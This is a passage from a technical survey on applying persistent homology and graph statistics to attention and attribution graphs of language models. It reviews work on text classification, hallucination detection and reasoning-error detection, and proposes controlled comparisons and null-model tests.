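Activation graphs have the same weakness as raw weights in an attribution graph, since a strong connection enters the filtration early even if its target barely affects the output.

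Most of the results are also about detection rather than explanation. A high Topological Uncertainty suggests that an input is unusual, but many changes inside the network could produce the same score. Only Gebhart and colleagues identify particular edges, so their subgraphs are the nearest equivalent to a circuit in an attribution graph. They used the subgraphs to classify images and did not test whether removing the edges would change the network's answer.

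## Results on attention graphs in language models

Most topological work on language models uses attention graphs, whose nodes are the tokens of a text and whose edges are attention weights. Researchers have used these graphs to detect machine-written text, ungrammatical sentences and false answers. The predictions are often good, but simpler statistics explain some of them.

### How attention graphs differ from attribution graphs

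Each attention block of a transformer contains several heads. For every token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can draw on, including the token itself, and these weights form that head's graph. The early studies used BERT, a 2018 Google model with 12 layers of 12 heads, so they had 144 graphs for every sentence.

An attention weight shows where a head takes information from, but not what information it takes or what effect this has. An edge in an attribution graph measures how much one node contributes to another. Attention graphs also leave out the MLPs and have no output node or negative edges.

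Attention graphs are much easier to obtain than attribution graphs, because the model computes the weights anyway and nobody has to train a transcoder. All the attention graphs for one text also have the same nodes, which makes heads and layers easy to compare. Nearly every pair of tokens has some weight, so researchers still have to choose a threshold, as with attribution graphs. Most also discard direction by replacing the two weights between a pair of tokens with their average or the larger one.

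### Counts at preset thresholds

Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, used BERT's attention graphs to distinguish human writing from text generated by the language models GPT-2 and GROVER. They cut every text to 128 tokens, which removed most differences in length, and trained a linear classifier on several sets of features.

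One set contains the numbers of components, loops, edges, directed cycles and strongly connected components (groups of tokens that can all reach one another along directed edges). These were computed at a few preset thresholds, so this part of the method is not threshold-free. Another set summarises the barcodes, for example by the sum and variance of the bar lengths. The table gives the accuracy obtained with the first set, where guessing would score 50%.

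| Method | Web pages, GPT-2 Small | Amazon reviews, GPT-2 XL | News, GROVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word and phrase counts | 68.1 | 54.2 | 56.9 |
| BERT, only the final classifier trained | 77.4 | 54.4 | 53.8 |
| BERT, score based on sentence probability | 78.8 | 59.3 | 53.0 |
| BERT, fully trained | 88.7 | 60.1 | 62.9 |
| Counts at preset thresholds | 86.9 | 59.6 | 63.0 |

The counts nearly matched a fully trained BERT. But some of them, such as the number of edges, are not topological, and the number of loops can be calculated from the numbers of edges, tokens and components. So this doesn't show that the way the edges connect produced the result.

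Kushnareva, Piontkovski and Piontkovskaya (2022), in *Betti numbers of attention graphs is all you really need*, classified text using only the numbers of components and loops in attention graphs at six thresholds. With all 144 heads, their classifier was about as good as BERT at judging grammar, film reviews and spam. They justify leaving out the barcode by noting that a weighted graph's Betti curves determine its barcode, but six thresholds give only a coarse sample of those curves.

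### Judging whether a sentence is acceptable

In *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, Cherniavskii, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2022) used the same kinds of features to predict whether sentences are grammatically acceptable. Their English data came from CoLA, a collection of sentences that linguists have labelled acceptable or, like "Maryann should leaving", unacceptable. They scored classifiers by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a classifier that gives every sentence the same label.

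On sentences from sources outside the training data, a BERT model trained for the task scored 0.536. A classifier that used only the average H0 bar length in each head, which is threshold-free, scored 0.542. One that used all the features, which again include counts at preset thresholds, scored 0.565. The gains were larger on sources in the training data, where the scores were 0.580, 0.635 and 0.725 respectively. On the Swedish test set, however, the classifier with all the features scored 0.478, below the Swedish BERT's 0.500.

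Cherniavskii and colleagues also used BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail. For each head, one rule picks the sentence with the shorter average H0 bar, meaning the sentence whose maximum spanning tree has the higher average attention weight.

A second rule compares the two graphs directly, after matching their tokens one to one. It adds edges from strongest to weakest and sums how much later each connection in one graph appears in the other. In one head, for example, "murmured" in the unacceptable "Cheryl had murmured Tara" joined the rest of its sentence at a distance of 0.47 (1 minus the attention weight). The corresponding connection for "trained" in "Cheryl had trained Tara" appeared at 0.65, which adds 0.18 to the total.

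With this second rule, a selected group of heads in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, chose the right sentence 88.9% of the time. People scored 88.6%, and RoBERTa's sentence probabilities scored 85.4%. However, Cherniavskii and colleagues used labelled pairs to select the heads and reported the best of five runs. A vote among all 144 heads, which requires no selection, scored 74.3%.

### H0 compared with simple attention statistics

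The baselines in that work were mostly language models, so they did not show whether persistent homology was better than a simpler summary of the same attention weights. In November 2026, AlMarri made that comparison on CoLA in *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability*.

AlMarri first trained BERT on the task, then computed H0 features for each sentence in four steps:

1. For each pair of tokens in a head, average the two attention weights and subtract the result from 1. This gives the distance D_ij = 1 − (P_ij + P_ji)/2.
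2. Find the minimum spanning tree. For a sentence of n tokens, its n − 1 edge lengths are the H0 deaths.
3. Summarise the deaths by their mean, standard deviation, maximum, sum, entropy and five percentiles.
4. Repeat this for all 144 heads, which gives 1,440 features.

The simple alternative used four numbers per head (576 in total): how evenly tokens spread their attention, how much they attend to themselves, how large their largest weight is, and how much the weights in the two directions differ. Two further controls used only sentence length. After removing duplicate sentences and conflicting labels, AlMarri trained a logistic regression on each feature set with the same settings. The table gives the MCC on 521 sentences from familiar sources and 497 from new ones.

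| Classifier | Familiar sources | New sources |
|---|---|---|
| H0 features | 0.585 | 0.438 |
| Simple attention statistics | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| BERT | 0.599 | 0.545 |
| Number of tokens | 0 | 0 |
| Numbers of words and characters, average word length | 0 | 0 |

H0 scored lower than the simple statistics on both sets, despite having more than twice as many features. On the new sources, it scored 0.070 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.140 lower to 0.001 higher. The gap to BERT was clearer, at 0.107 with an interval from 0.041 to 0.174. On the familiar sources, neither difference was statistically clear.

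Length is unlikely to explain the H0 score, because both length controls simply labelled every sentence acceptable. But the H0 features do contain the length. The sum of the deaths, S, divided by their mean, d, is the number of tree edges, so

n = 1 + S/d.

If the deaths have a mean of 0.8 and a sum of 4.0, there are five of them, so the sentence has six tokens. A linear classifier cannot easily compute the ratio of sum to mean, but a more flexible one could. On a task where length predicts the label, the more flexible classifier might appear to have learned from topology when it had only learned to count tokens.

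AlMarri also shows that averaging the two directions can hide asymmetry. If three tokens each give a weight of 1/3 to every token, including themselves, both H0 deaths are 2/3. Raising the weights from the first token to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first by 0.1, and lowering the three reverse weights by 0.1, makes attention circulate around the tokens. Every average is still 1/3, so the H0 deaths don't change, but the simple statistic for asymmetry rises from 0 to 0.13. This loss of information may be one reason for the difference in scores, though AlMarri did not test it.

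The study covers one dataset and one BERT model, with one fit for each set of features. Using the same settings for 1,440 features as for 576 may have put H0 at a disadvantage. The scores for H0 and the simple statistics are available only as totals, so nobody can recalculate them from individual predictions.

The choice of sources adds uncertainty. The 497 new sentences come from only six sources, one of which supplies 210. When AlMarri resampled individual sentences, the interval for BERT's score of 0.545 ran from 0.464 to 0.623. Resampling whole sources widened it to between 0.290 and 0.673.

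The results give no reason to prefer H0 to the simple statistics. However, H0 could score lower on its own and still add information that the simple statistics lack. AlMarri did not train a classifier on both sets of features together, which would have tested this.

### Connecting an answer to its prompt

More recent work is on detecting hallucinations, which are statements that are false or unsupported by the supplied text. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev et al., 2025) introduced TOHA, a method for models that answer from a given document. TOHA measures how strongly an attention head connects the answer to the prompt.

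TOHA defines the distance between two tokens as 1 minus the attention weight between them. It sets all distances within the prompt to zero, computes the H0 barcode and adds up the bar lengths. The total equals the length of the shortest forest that attaches every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens.

Suppose the first answer token attends to a prompt token with weight 0.7, the second answer token attends to the first with weight 0.6, and the other weights are small. The forest then has edges of length 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, an average of 0.35 per answer token. If the first answer token's weight on the prompt token is 0.2 instead, that edge grows to 0.8 and the average rises to 0.6.

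Bazarova and colleagues used 100 labelled answers to find up to ten heads in which this average was higher for hallucinations, then averaged over those heads. They measured performance by AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5. Across five models and up to five datasets, TOHA had the best or joint-best score in 15 of 21 comparisons. With Mistral-7B, it scored 0.96 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, but only 0.60 on summaries of news articles.

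They also trained classifiers on different features of the attention graphs from all heads. These are some of the AUC scores on two question-answering datasets:

| Features | Mistral-7B, MS MARCO | Mistral-7B, CoQA | Llama-2-7B, MS MARCO | Llama-2-7B, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOHA's divergence | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Distance between prompt and answer barcodes | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
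| Standard barcode and graph features | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Attention entropy | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Attention to the first token | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The standard features, such as the total bar length, did worse than entropy on Mistral and better on Llama. TOHA's advantage must therefore come largely from separating the prompt from the answer. In a second test that supports this, Bazarova and colleagues used the spanning tree of the whole graph instead, and the AUC on CoQA fell from about 0.9 to 0.75 for one model and 0.60 for the other.

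TOHA also beat a simpler measure that separates the prompt from the answer, so this separation does not fully explain TOHA's performance. The simpler measure compares how much attention an answer token gives to the prompt and to earlier answer tokens. When heads were chosen the same way, it scored 0.76 on CoQA with Llama-2-7B, while TOHA scored 0.90.

An even simpler statistic might do as well: 1 minus the average of each answer token's largest attention weight on an earlier token. In these models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so linking each answer token to the earlier token it attends to most always forms a forest that attaches the whole answer to the prompt. TOHA's forest cannot be longer than this one, and the two have equal lengths whenever every answer token gives more than half of its attention to one earlier token. In that case, TOHA's score for a head equals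 the simpler statistic, which can be computed without topology. Bazarova and colleagues did not include this statistic in their comparisons.

### Following loops through the layers

Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey (2026), in *HalluZig*, look at how attention changes from layer to layer. An ordinary filtration can only add edges, but between two layers some edges appear and others disappear. Zigzag persistence allows both. It places the union of each pair of neighbouring graphs between them,

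G₁ ⊆ G₁ ∪ G₂ ⊇ G₂ ⊆ G₂ ∪ G₃ ⊇ G₃ …,

and records how long each component or loop lasts. Births and deaths are now positions in the sequence of layers instead of attention thresholds.

HalluZig averages the heads in each layer, keeps the strongest 10% of attention weights and tracks loops across the layers. It discards short bars and gives a summary of the rest to a classifier. It covers every layer, but at only one threshold. In tests that kept between 5% and 30% of the weights, the AUC ranged from 71 to 74 with a persistence image, the best-performing summary, and from 67 to 75 with the entropy of the bar lengths.

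On passages in which people had marked hallucinations, persistence images had an average AUC of about 79 for each of three models. The baseline, which uses how much each token attends to itself, scored between 68 and 72. Results on two question-answering datasets were less consistent. The main tables give the best run, but an appendix gives the average of five runs. The spectral baseline uses eigenvalues of a matrix built from the attention graph.

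| Dataset | Model | HalluZig, best run | HalluZig, average | Spectral baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3 | 65.9 | 58.9 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 64.1 | 62.1 | 53.9 |
| NQ-Open | Llama-3.1-8B | 73.0 | 68.3 | 74.8 |
| NQ-Open | Llama-3.2-3B | 71.2 | 67.3 | 69.3 |

On average, HalluZig beat the spectral baseline on TruthfulQA but not on NQ-Open.

Samaga and colleagues also trained a classifier on loops from Vicuna-7B and applied it to Llama-3-8B without retraining. It beat the attention baseline by 3%, and transfer from Llama to Vicuna beat the baseline by 7%. They suggest that different models may show similar dynamics when they hallucinate. A more modest explanation is that both models processed the same annotated passages, so their attention may have responded similarly to the same text.

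Length could also account for part of the result. A text of 100 tokens has 4,950 token pairs, and keeping a tenth of them gives 495 edges and at least 396 loops. At 200 tokens, the same rule gives at least 1,791 loops. A longer passage also has more chances to contain an error, and one error is enough to label the whole passage a hallucination. Samaga and colleagues don't report controlling for length, though doing so would be more important here than it was for CoLA.

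Tracking loops between layers helps. A version that computed persistent homology separately in each layer had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, almost 13 points lower than the full method's. Using only the first 70% of the layers was enough to reach 98% of the full method's F1 score.

### Curvature and graph neural networks

Other detectors use attention graphs without persistence. Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, start from the Forman–Ricci curvature of each edge, which rises with the total weight at the edge's two ends and falls with a penalty that depends on the neighbouring edges. They interpret low values as bottlenecks, where much of the information has to pass through one connection.

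In the last layer of all four models studied, curvature tended to be lower for hallucinated answers. Hallucinated answers also went with more widely spread attention in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but with tokens attending more to themselves in Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B.

Curvature is slow to compute, so their detector uses two substitutes. One is attention entropy, and the other is the "outgoingness" of an edge, which is the total attention its two tokens give to other tokens. Because each token's weights sum to 1, this equals 2 minus the attention the two tokens give to themselves. A linear classifier on these features beat both the spectral baseline and a method that compares several generated answers in 13 of 16 comparisons. This result supports simple attention statistics more directly than curvature.

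Comparing scores between papers would be misleading. On TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1 8B, the spectral baseline scored 58.9 in tests by Samaga and colleagues and between 78 and 81 in tests by Jalilifard and colleagues. This gap of about 20 points is larger than most differences between methods within either paper. The two teams used different models to label the answers and different sampling settings.

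*Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) introduces CHARM, a method in which a graph neural network learns which attention patterns help detect hallucinations. Each node represents a token and stores its attention to itself and, optionally, its internal activations. Each edge stores the attention weights between two tokens from all layers and heads. The network updates each token's description using those of the tokens it attends to. Unlike a barcode, CHARM keeps the direction of the edges and the identity of the tokens.

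On two datasets with labels for individual tokens, CHARM had AUCs of 74.8 and 75.4, compared with 73.0 and 74.4 for the best alternatives. Frasca and colleagues also tested whether the graph mattered by removing the edges and retraining. The AUC fell from 75.4 to 70.8 on news summaries, but only from 81.7 to 80.6 on mathematics problems. The connections between tokens therefore carry some information, though much less on the mathematics problems.

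CHARM uses a threshold, but its exact value made little difference. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.001 increased the average graph from about 7,500 edges to 198,000, while the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure suited to rare errors, fell only from 41.0 to 40.1. Avoiding the threshold would therefore hardly affect the result for this kind of detector. There is no reported head-to-head comparison of CHARM or the curvature-based detector with TOHA or HalluZig, so it is unclear whether persistence has any advantage over the first two.

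### Point clouds of hidden states

Persistent homology can also describe the vectors that a model computes at each layer. Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, represent each prompt by the vector at its last token, so a set of prompts becomes a point cloud. At every layer they connect each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, fill in the cliques and use zigzag persistence to track the holes from layer to layer. In four models, they found a phase of rapid rearrangement, then a stable middle phase, a transition and a final rearrangement before the output. They also used the method to choose layers to remove, with results comparable to existing methods. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (2025) applies persistent homology to the internal representations of language models under adversarial inputs. These point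 clouds show how a model arranges many prompts relative to one another, but not how it processes a single prompt.

### From prediction to mechanism

TOHA comes closest to identifying which part of the model produces its signal. The heads it selects are often among the 25 strongest copying heads, which match the current pattern to an earlier occurrence and copy what followed. Such heads tend to attend to the first token when there is nothing to copy, and Bazarova and colleagues saw this more often in hallucinated answers. Averaging over only the four strongest copying heads, chosen without labelled hallucinations, still gave an AUC of 0.89 on CoQA with Llama-2-7B, but only 0.77 with Mistral-7B.

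This suggests that some hallucinations occur when the model fails to copy from the document. The explanation is incomplete because the first token belongs to the prompt, and strong attention to it shortens TOHA's forest. The score can rise only if these heads attend even more strongly to the tokens they copy than to the first token. Jalilifard and colleagues add that an answer token can be strongly connected to an irrelevant part of the prompt, which TOHA would count as evidence against hallucination.

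Their own explanation has a similar gap. They acknowledge that their features cannot distinguish a failure to share context from a fact the model never learned, or from the harmless tendency to attend to punctuation and first tokens. HalluZig averages the heads, which makes it hard to trace a loop to any one head.

The evidence for all these explanations is correlational. Researchers compared attention patterns with labels but did not change the attention of the suspected heads to see whether the answer changed. The studies therefore support using attention graphs for prediction in several tasks, but they provide little evidence about what causes the errors.

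## Testing a persistence summary on attribution graphs

Three studies from 2026 use attribution graphs to predict whether a language model has made a mistake. They summarise each graph with ordinary statistics, such as its number of edges, density and path lengths, and none computes a barcode. A persistence summary is useful for prediction only if it improves on these statistics and on simpler measurements such as graph size.

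### Wrong reasoning steps and wrong lines of code

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) presents circuit-based reasoning verification (CRV), a method for finding mistakes in chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. CRV builds one attribution graph per step, traced from the step's last token. Zhao and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, using Boolean expressions, arithmetic and GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

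They kept at most 4,096 feature nodes in each graph and pruned it to the parts that account for about 80% of the influence. They then computed three groups of statistics:

- global statistics, including the number of active features, the number of feature and error nodes left after pruning, and the model's confidence in its next token;
- node statistics, including the average influence, the spread of the activations and the number of features in each layer;
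- topological statistics, including the number of edges, the density, the number of connected components, how central the most central node is, and the shortest path from any token to any logit.

A gradient-boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, uses these numbers to predict whether the step is wrong. The edge count and density determine the number of nodes, and the counts of edges, nodes and components determine the number of independent loops. CRV therefore already has both Betti numbers at one pruning level, and a barcode would add them at the other levels.

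*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same statistics and the same kind of classifier to code. Gemma-2 2B wrote short programs in Python, Java and C++, and GPT-4o labelled each line as correct or wrong. The researchers built a graph for each line, with a node threshold of 0.8 and at most 8,192 feature nodes.

The table gives the AUC for both studies; random guessing scores 50. The fourth column shows the best result from a classifier trained on one other task or language. The baselines are scores based on the model's confidence or its internal states.

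| Task | Share wrong | Trained on the same task | Trained on another task | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 0.2% | 75.9 | 61.6 | 58.8 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 92.5 | 69.6 | 76.5 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 70.2 | 57.0 | 62.6 |
| Python | 18.4% | 79.9 | 55.4 | 51.4 |
| Java | 38.3% | 68.1 | 62.2 | 57.5 |
| C++ | 33.2% | 72.2 | 59.3 | 59.1 |

The graph statistics beat every baseline when the classifier was trained on the same task, but they transfer poorly. On arithmetic and GSM8K, a classifier trained on other tasks did worse than a simple confidence score. Training on all three reasoning tasks together gave 90.5 on arithmetic and 70.6 on GSM8K, so one classifier can learn several kinds of error, but it needs examples of each. Transfer between programming languages looks slightly better, but the Java and C++ tasks are translations of the Python ones, which makes this an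 easier test than transfer to new problems.

Even the arithmetic score would be hard to use in practice. A threshold that catches 95% of the wrong steps also flags 37% of the correct ones. Since only 1.2% of the steps are wrong, about 97% of the flags would be false alarms.

The topological statistics contributed the least. Leaving them out lowered the arithmetic AUC from 92.5 to 90.9, while leaving out the node statistics lowered it to 88.3 and leaving out the global ones to 89.6. The arithmetic test set has only about 370 wrong steps, which gives each AUC a standard error of roughly one point. Comparing two classifiers on the same steps is more precise, but a drop of 1.6 points is still small. This drop is the study's only direct evidence of how much the arrangement of the edges helps, and it also reflects the loss of simpler quantities, such as the number of edges and their average weight.

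### Length and position

Some of CRV's success may come from the length of the text. Its transcoders allow at most 128 active features per layer at each token, or 4,096 over Llama's 32 layers. The total number of active features, which Zhao and colleagues list among the highly predictive statistics on GSM8K, is therefore probably almost proportional to the number of tokens so far. Longer problems are also harder. The model's final answers were correct for 94.8% of arithmetic expressions with three operators but only 52.8% of those with ten.

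The CRV paper found that CRV still outperformed the baselines when it compared only expressions with the same number of operators. But steps within an expression still differ in position, and position is informative about whether a step is wrong. This is because the paper discarded every step after the first wrong one to avoid ambiguous labels, so a wrong step is always the last one kept from its problem.

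In another check, they built graphs from the last token of the previous step, before the model began the step in question. This lowered the AUC on arithmetic from 92.5 to 86.0. It made almost no difference on GSM8K (70.3 against 70.2), so the classifier there may be recognising difficult problems rather than the trace of a failed calculation.

Position is a bigger concern for code. Under the labelling instructions, GPT-4o had to mark every line after a requirements violation as wrong too, although a syntax error affected only its own line. If the first error in a ten-line program is a requirements violation at line 6, lines 6 to 10 are all labelled wrong, and line number alone separates the two labels perfectly. Later lines also have more text before them, and so more active features. None of the eight baselines uses the line number. He and colleagues found that the AUC rose from about 80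 to nearly 92 as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines. They attribute this to richer internal activity, but a classifier that had partly learned position could show the same trend.

### Answers based on retrieved documents

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, study models that answer questions from documents supplied with the prompt. They traced Llama 3 8B Instruct on three question-answering datasets, with 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from each, and merged the features at each token so that nodes represent tokens instead of features. They compared six statistics:

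- the longest directed path;
- the average number of edges per node;
- the density;
- the share of node triples with no edges between them;
- the share of triples in which two nodes feed the third;
- the highest PageRank, which measures how far a single node dominates the flow.

Graphs for correct answers had longer paths, more edges and fewer unconnected triples, and depended less on one dominant node. The pattern was similar in all three datasets and in a second model, Qwen-3 8B.

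Motif analysis counts small patterns, such as triples of nodes, and its results depend heavily on density. If 10% of the pairs of nodes have an edge and the edges fall at random, 0.9³, or 73%, of triples have none. At 20%, 51% have none. The average number of edges, the density and the share of unconnected triples may therefore all reflect the same difference, that correct answers had denser graphs. Guo and colleagues don't report a pruning level, although changing it would change the density and could change the longest path.

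They also trained a neural network to classify the graphs, using half of the answers for training and half for testing. Its average accuracy was 11.53% higher than that of a baseline that asks the same model whether its answer is correct. (This may be a relative gain, since elsewhere they describe a rise from 56.5% to 61.6% as 9%.) The network's input includes the whole graph as well as the six statistics, so the result does not show which of them helped. They also used no other baseline. A classifier trained only on the numbers of nodes and edges would have been a useful second one, especially since Huntsman found a correlation that came from graph size.

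### A step-by-step comparison

A fair test of persistence would change only the summary. Arithmetic is a good place to start because Zhao and colleagues have released their labelled steps and transcoders, and a program and a second language model had to agree on every label. The Boolean test set has only about 50 wrong steps, which would give each AUC a standard error of about four points.

1. Use the same steps and labels as CRV, and put all the steps from one problem in either the training set or the test set.
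2. Trace one graph per step and compute the edge scores once, without pruning. The limit of 4,096 feature nodes is already a kind of pruning, since a prompt of 100 tokens can have up to 409,600 active features, so repeat a sample of the graphs with a higher limit.
3. Compute the barcode and convert it to a fixed number of values, for example the average height of each Betti curve over 20 ranges of the threshold.
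4. Train the same classifier on each of the feature sets in the table below, with the same tuning.
5. Repeat the test on tasks that were not used for training.
6. Report the differences in AUC with intervals that come from resampling whole problems, because steps from one problem are not independent.

Each row of the table contains everything in the rows above it.

| Feature set | What it adds | What it controls for |
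|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Probability of the top token, entropy | The model's own uncertainty |
| Size | Numbers of tokens, nodes and edges; position of the step | Length and difficulty |
| Weights | Quantiles of the edge scores and node influences | How evenly influence is spread |
| Fixed level | CRV's statistics at 80% | What one pruned graph already gives |
| Barcode | Averaged Betti curves | |

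The decisive comparison is between the last two rows. AlMarri's study of attention graphs lacked a combined classifier of this kind.

The quantiles are essential because the H1 part of a dense graph's barcode is almost the same as the list of its edge scores. If nodes enter at their influence, the H0 births are the influences. Only the H0 deaths depend much on how the edges are arranged, and they are a small part of the summary.

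Another comparison tests the main advantage claimed for a threshold-free method, that the analyst doesn't have to choose a pruning threshold. The analyst computes CRV's statistics at several pruning levels, such as 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, then trains one classifier per level and another on all the levels together. If the AUC hardly changes from level to level, avoiding the choice has little practical value for this task. If the combined classifier does as well as the barcode, statistics from a few pruning levels are enough, much as Parekh's ensembles and the MIB benchmark cover several sizes without topology.

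A barcode classifier trained on arithmetic would have to score above 62.6 on GSM8K to beat the best confidence score, a baseline that needs no graph. A CRV classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.0, so a barcode classifier could transfer to the new task better than CRV and still be worse than that baseline.

### Shuffling the weights

Null models are randomised graphs that keep some properties of the real graphs. If barcodes from the randomised graphs predict errors as well as barcodes from the real graphs, the shared properties are enough to explain the result.

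The simplest null model keeps every node and edge and randomly shuffles the weights among the edges, so only the placement of the weights changes. The five-node graph from earlier has the undirected weights 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and its H0 deaths are the four largest. After a shuffle, the four strongest edges are equally likely to be any of the 15 sets of four. Eight of those sets connect all the nodes without a loop, so 53% of shuffles give the same H0 deaths. This graph's barcode is therefore no evidence that its weights are placed non-randomly.

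Shuffling edge scores is less straightforward because it breaks the flow rule that the scores into a feature and the scores out of it each add up to its influence. A real graph could therefore differ from its shuffled copies only because it follows this rule. The analyst can instead shuffle the raw weights and recompute the shares and scores, which restores the flow but changes the list of scores. Union-find is fast enough to run both versions, so the analyst can control for the list of scores with the first and the flow rule with the second.

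An analyst can also check a classifier directly by replacing every graph with one shuffled copy, recomputing the barcodes and retraining. Girrbach and colleagues used the same kind of shuffle to test neural persistence. If the classifier scores 91 with barcodes from the real graphs and 90 with barcodes from the shuffled graphs, the arrangement of the weights explains at most about one point of the score.

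### Rewiring with degree and layer order fixed

A second null model changes which nodes are connected. It replaces two edges, A → C and B → D, with A → D and B → C, provided the new edges do not already exist and still run from earlier to later computation. After many swaps, every node has as many incoming and outgoing edges as before, but different neighbours. A difference between the persistence summaries of the original and rewired graphs suggests that the original has structure beyond a few highly connected nodes.

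Rewiring works on pruned graphs but may fail on unpruned ones. If almost every permitted edge is present, there are hardly any new edges to swap in, so the randomised graphs are nearly identical to the original. A dense graph needs a version that moves weight between existing edges. It takes four edges, A → C, A → D, B → C and B → D, adds a small amount to the weights of the first and last, and subtracts the same amount from the other two. The total weight into and out of every node stays the same, so the flow rule still holds and no node's influence changes.

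Suppose A → C and B → D have scores of 0.4, while A → D and B → C have scores of 0.1. Moving 0.15 from each stronger edge to a weaker one gives all four edges a score of 0.25. As the threshold falls, the two routes in the original graph stay separate until 0.1, whereas all four nodes in the new graph join at 0.25 and a loop appears at the same threshold. Each node has the same influence in both graphs, so a classifier that tells them apart must be using how the routes connect.

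Researchers often report such a comparison as a z-score, which is the difference between the real value and the average across the randomised graphs, divided by their standard deviation. For counts of loops or motifs, z-scores increase with graph size. Two separate copies of a graph have twice the excess but only √2 times the standard deviation, so their combined z-score is 41% higher even though the structure is the same. A relative difference, such as 10% more than the randomised average, is safer for comparing prompts of different lengths.

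### Matching graphs by size

The third null model keeps the graphs unchanged and shuffles the labels only among graphs of similar size. This tests whether correct and wrong steps differ in a way that graph size doesn't explain.

The following numbers are invented. Each is the total length of the finite H0 bars in one graph. Six of the graphs are for correct steps and six are for wrong ones.

| | Graphs with about 200 nodes | Graphs with about 600 nodes |
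|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 10, 11, 13, 14, 15 | 33 |
| Wrong steps | 12 | 30, 31, 32, 34, 35 |

The average is 16 for correct steps and 29 for wrong ones, a difference of 13. A permutation test measures how often random labels would give a difference at least this large. Of the 924 ways to choose which six of the twelve graphs to call wrong, 27 give such a difference, so p = 27/924, or about 0.03. An analyst might conclude that wrong steps have longer bars.

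But five of the six wrong steps have large graphs, and large graphs have larger totals. To control for size, we rearrange the labels but keep one wrong label among the six small graphs and five among the six large ones. Of the 6 × 6 = 36 possible arrangements, 26 give a difference of at least 13 (p = 0.72), so graph size can account for the apparent effect.

With thousands of steps, the analyst can match more finely, on the numbers of tokens, nodes and edges and on the position of the step. If errors make graphs larger, matching removes part of a genuine effect, but a simple node count would detect that part without any topology.

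### Repeating the test on paraphrases, transcoders and extraction methods

A summary that changes whenever someone rewords the prompt or retrains the transcoder describes the method more than the model. Three studies from 2026 measured how much circuits vary under such changes. All three examined circuits made of a model's own components instead of transcoder features, so their figures can guide what to check but don't predict how much attribution graphs will vary.

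In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models in the open Pythia family, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, and the researchers varied only how rare the tokens were. In the largest model, two circuits from different samples of equally rare tokens shared an average of 38.5% of their combined edges. Circuits from tokens of different rarity shared 36.6%. Rarity therefore added little to the already large variation between samples.

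They then tested whether the differences mattered, and found that the circuits did the same job despite looking different. Edges that appeared for only one level of rarity improved performance on the other levels 81% to 97% as much as on their own level. In all but the smallest model, edges shared by most of the levels recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

Barcodes could be misleading in the same way. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer tokens were also larger, so their barcodes would probably have differed too. The test on attribution graphs should therefore measure the distance between barcodes of repeats, and count a difference between groups only if it is clearly larger than that distance. If rewording a prompt moves its barcode by 0.08 on average, a typical distance of 0.09 between correct and wrong steps is of little use.

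The analyst can make the repeats by rewording the instructions around each problem. The wording of the reasoning step has to stay the same, or the step's label may no longer apply.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a way to guarantee that a result does not depend on a few examples. They delete each example with probability p, extract a circuit from the rest and repeat this 1,000 times. A component stays in the certified circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs. Suppose someone then changes r of the examples. With probability p^r, the random deletions remove all of the changed examples, and the run is the same as it would have been without the changes. The share can therefore move by at most 1 − p^r, and the component keeps its majority if τ − (1 − p^r) is at least one half. This gives

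r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p.

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the paper's default for image models, the limit is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one changed example. Covering five would require deleting about 89% of the examples in every run. On the IOI task with GPT-2 Small, the certified circuit reached perfect accuracy with 12.9% of the edges, while the ordinary method needed 30%.

The argument applies to any yes-or-no conclusion from a set of prompts, such as whether wrong steps have longer H0 bars on average. An analyst could therefore certify a claim about barcodes without certifying individual features. The guarantee covers changes to the prompts but not to the transcoder.

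In one encouraging result, Zhao and colleagues trained their transcoders further on chat data and repeated the CRV experiments, and the AUCs changed by less than two points on every task. A harder test would be to train the classifier on graphs from one transcoder and apply it to graphs from another. The analyst could also compare per-layer with cross-layer transcoders, and features with neurons. These checks are especially important for barcodes because of near-duplicate features.

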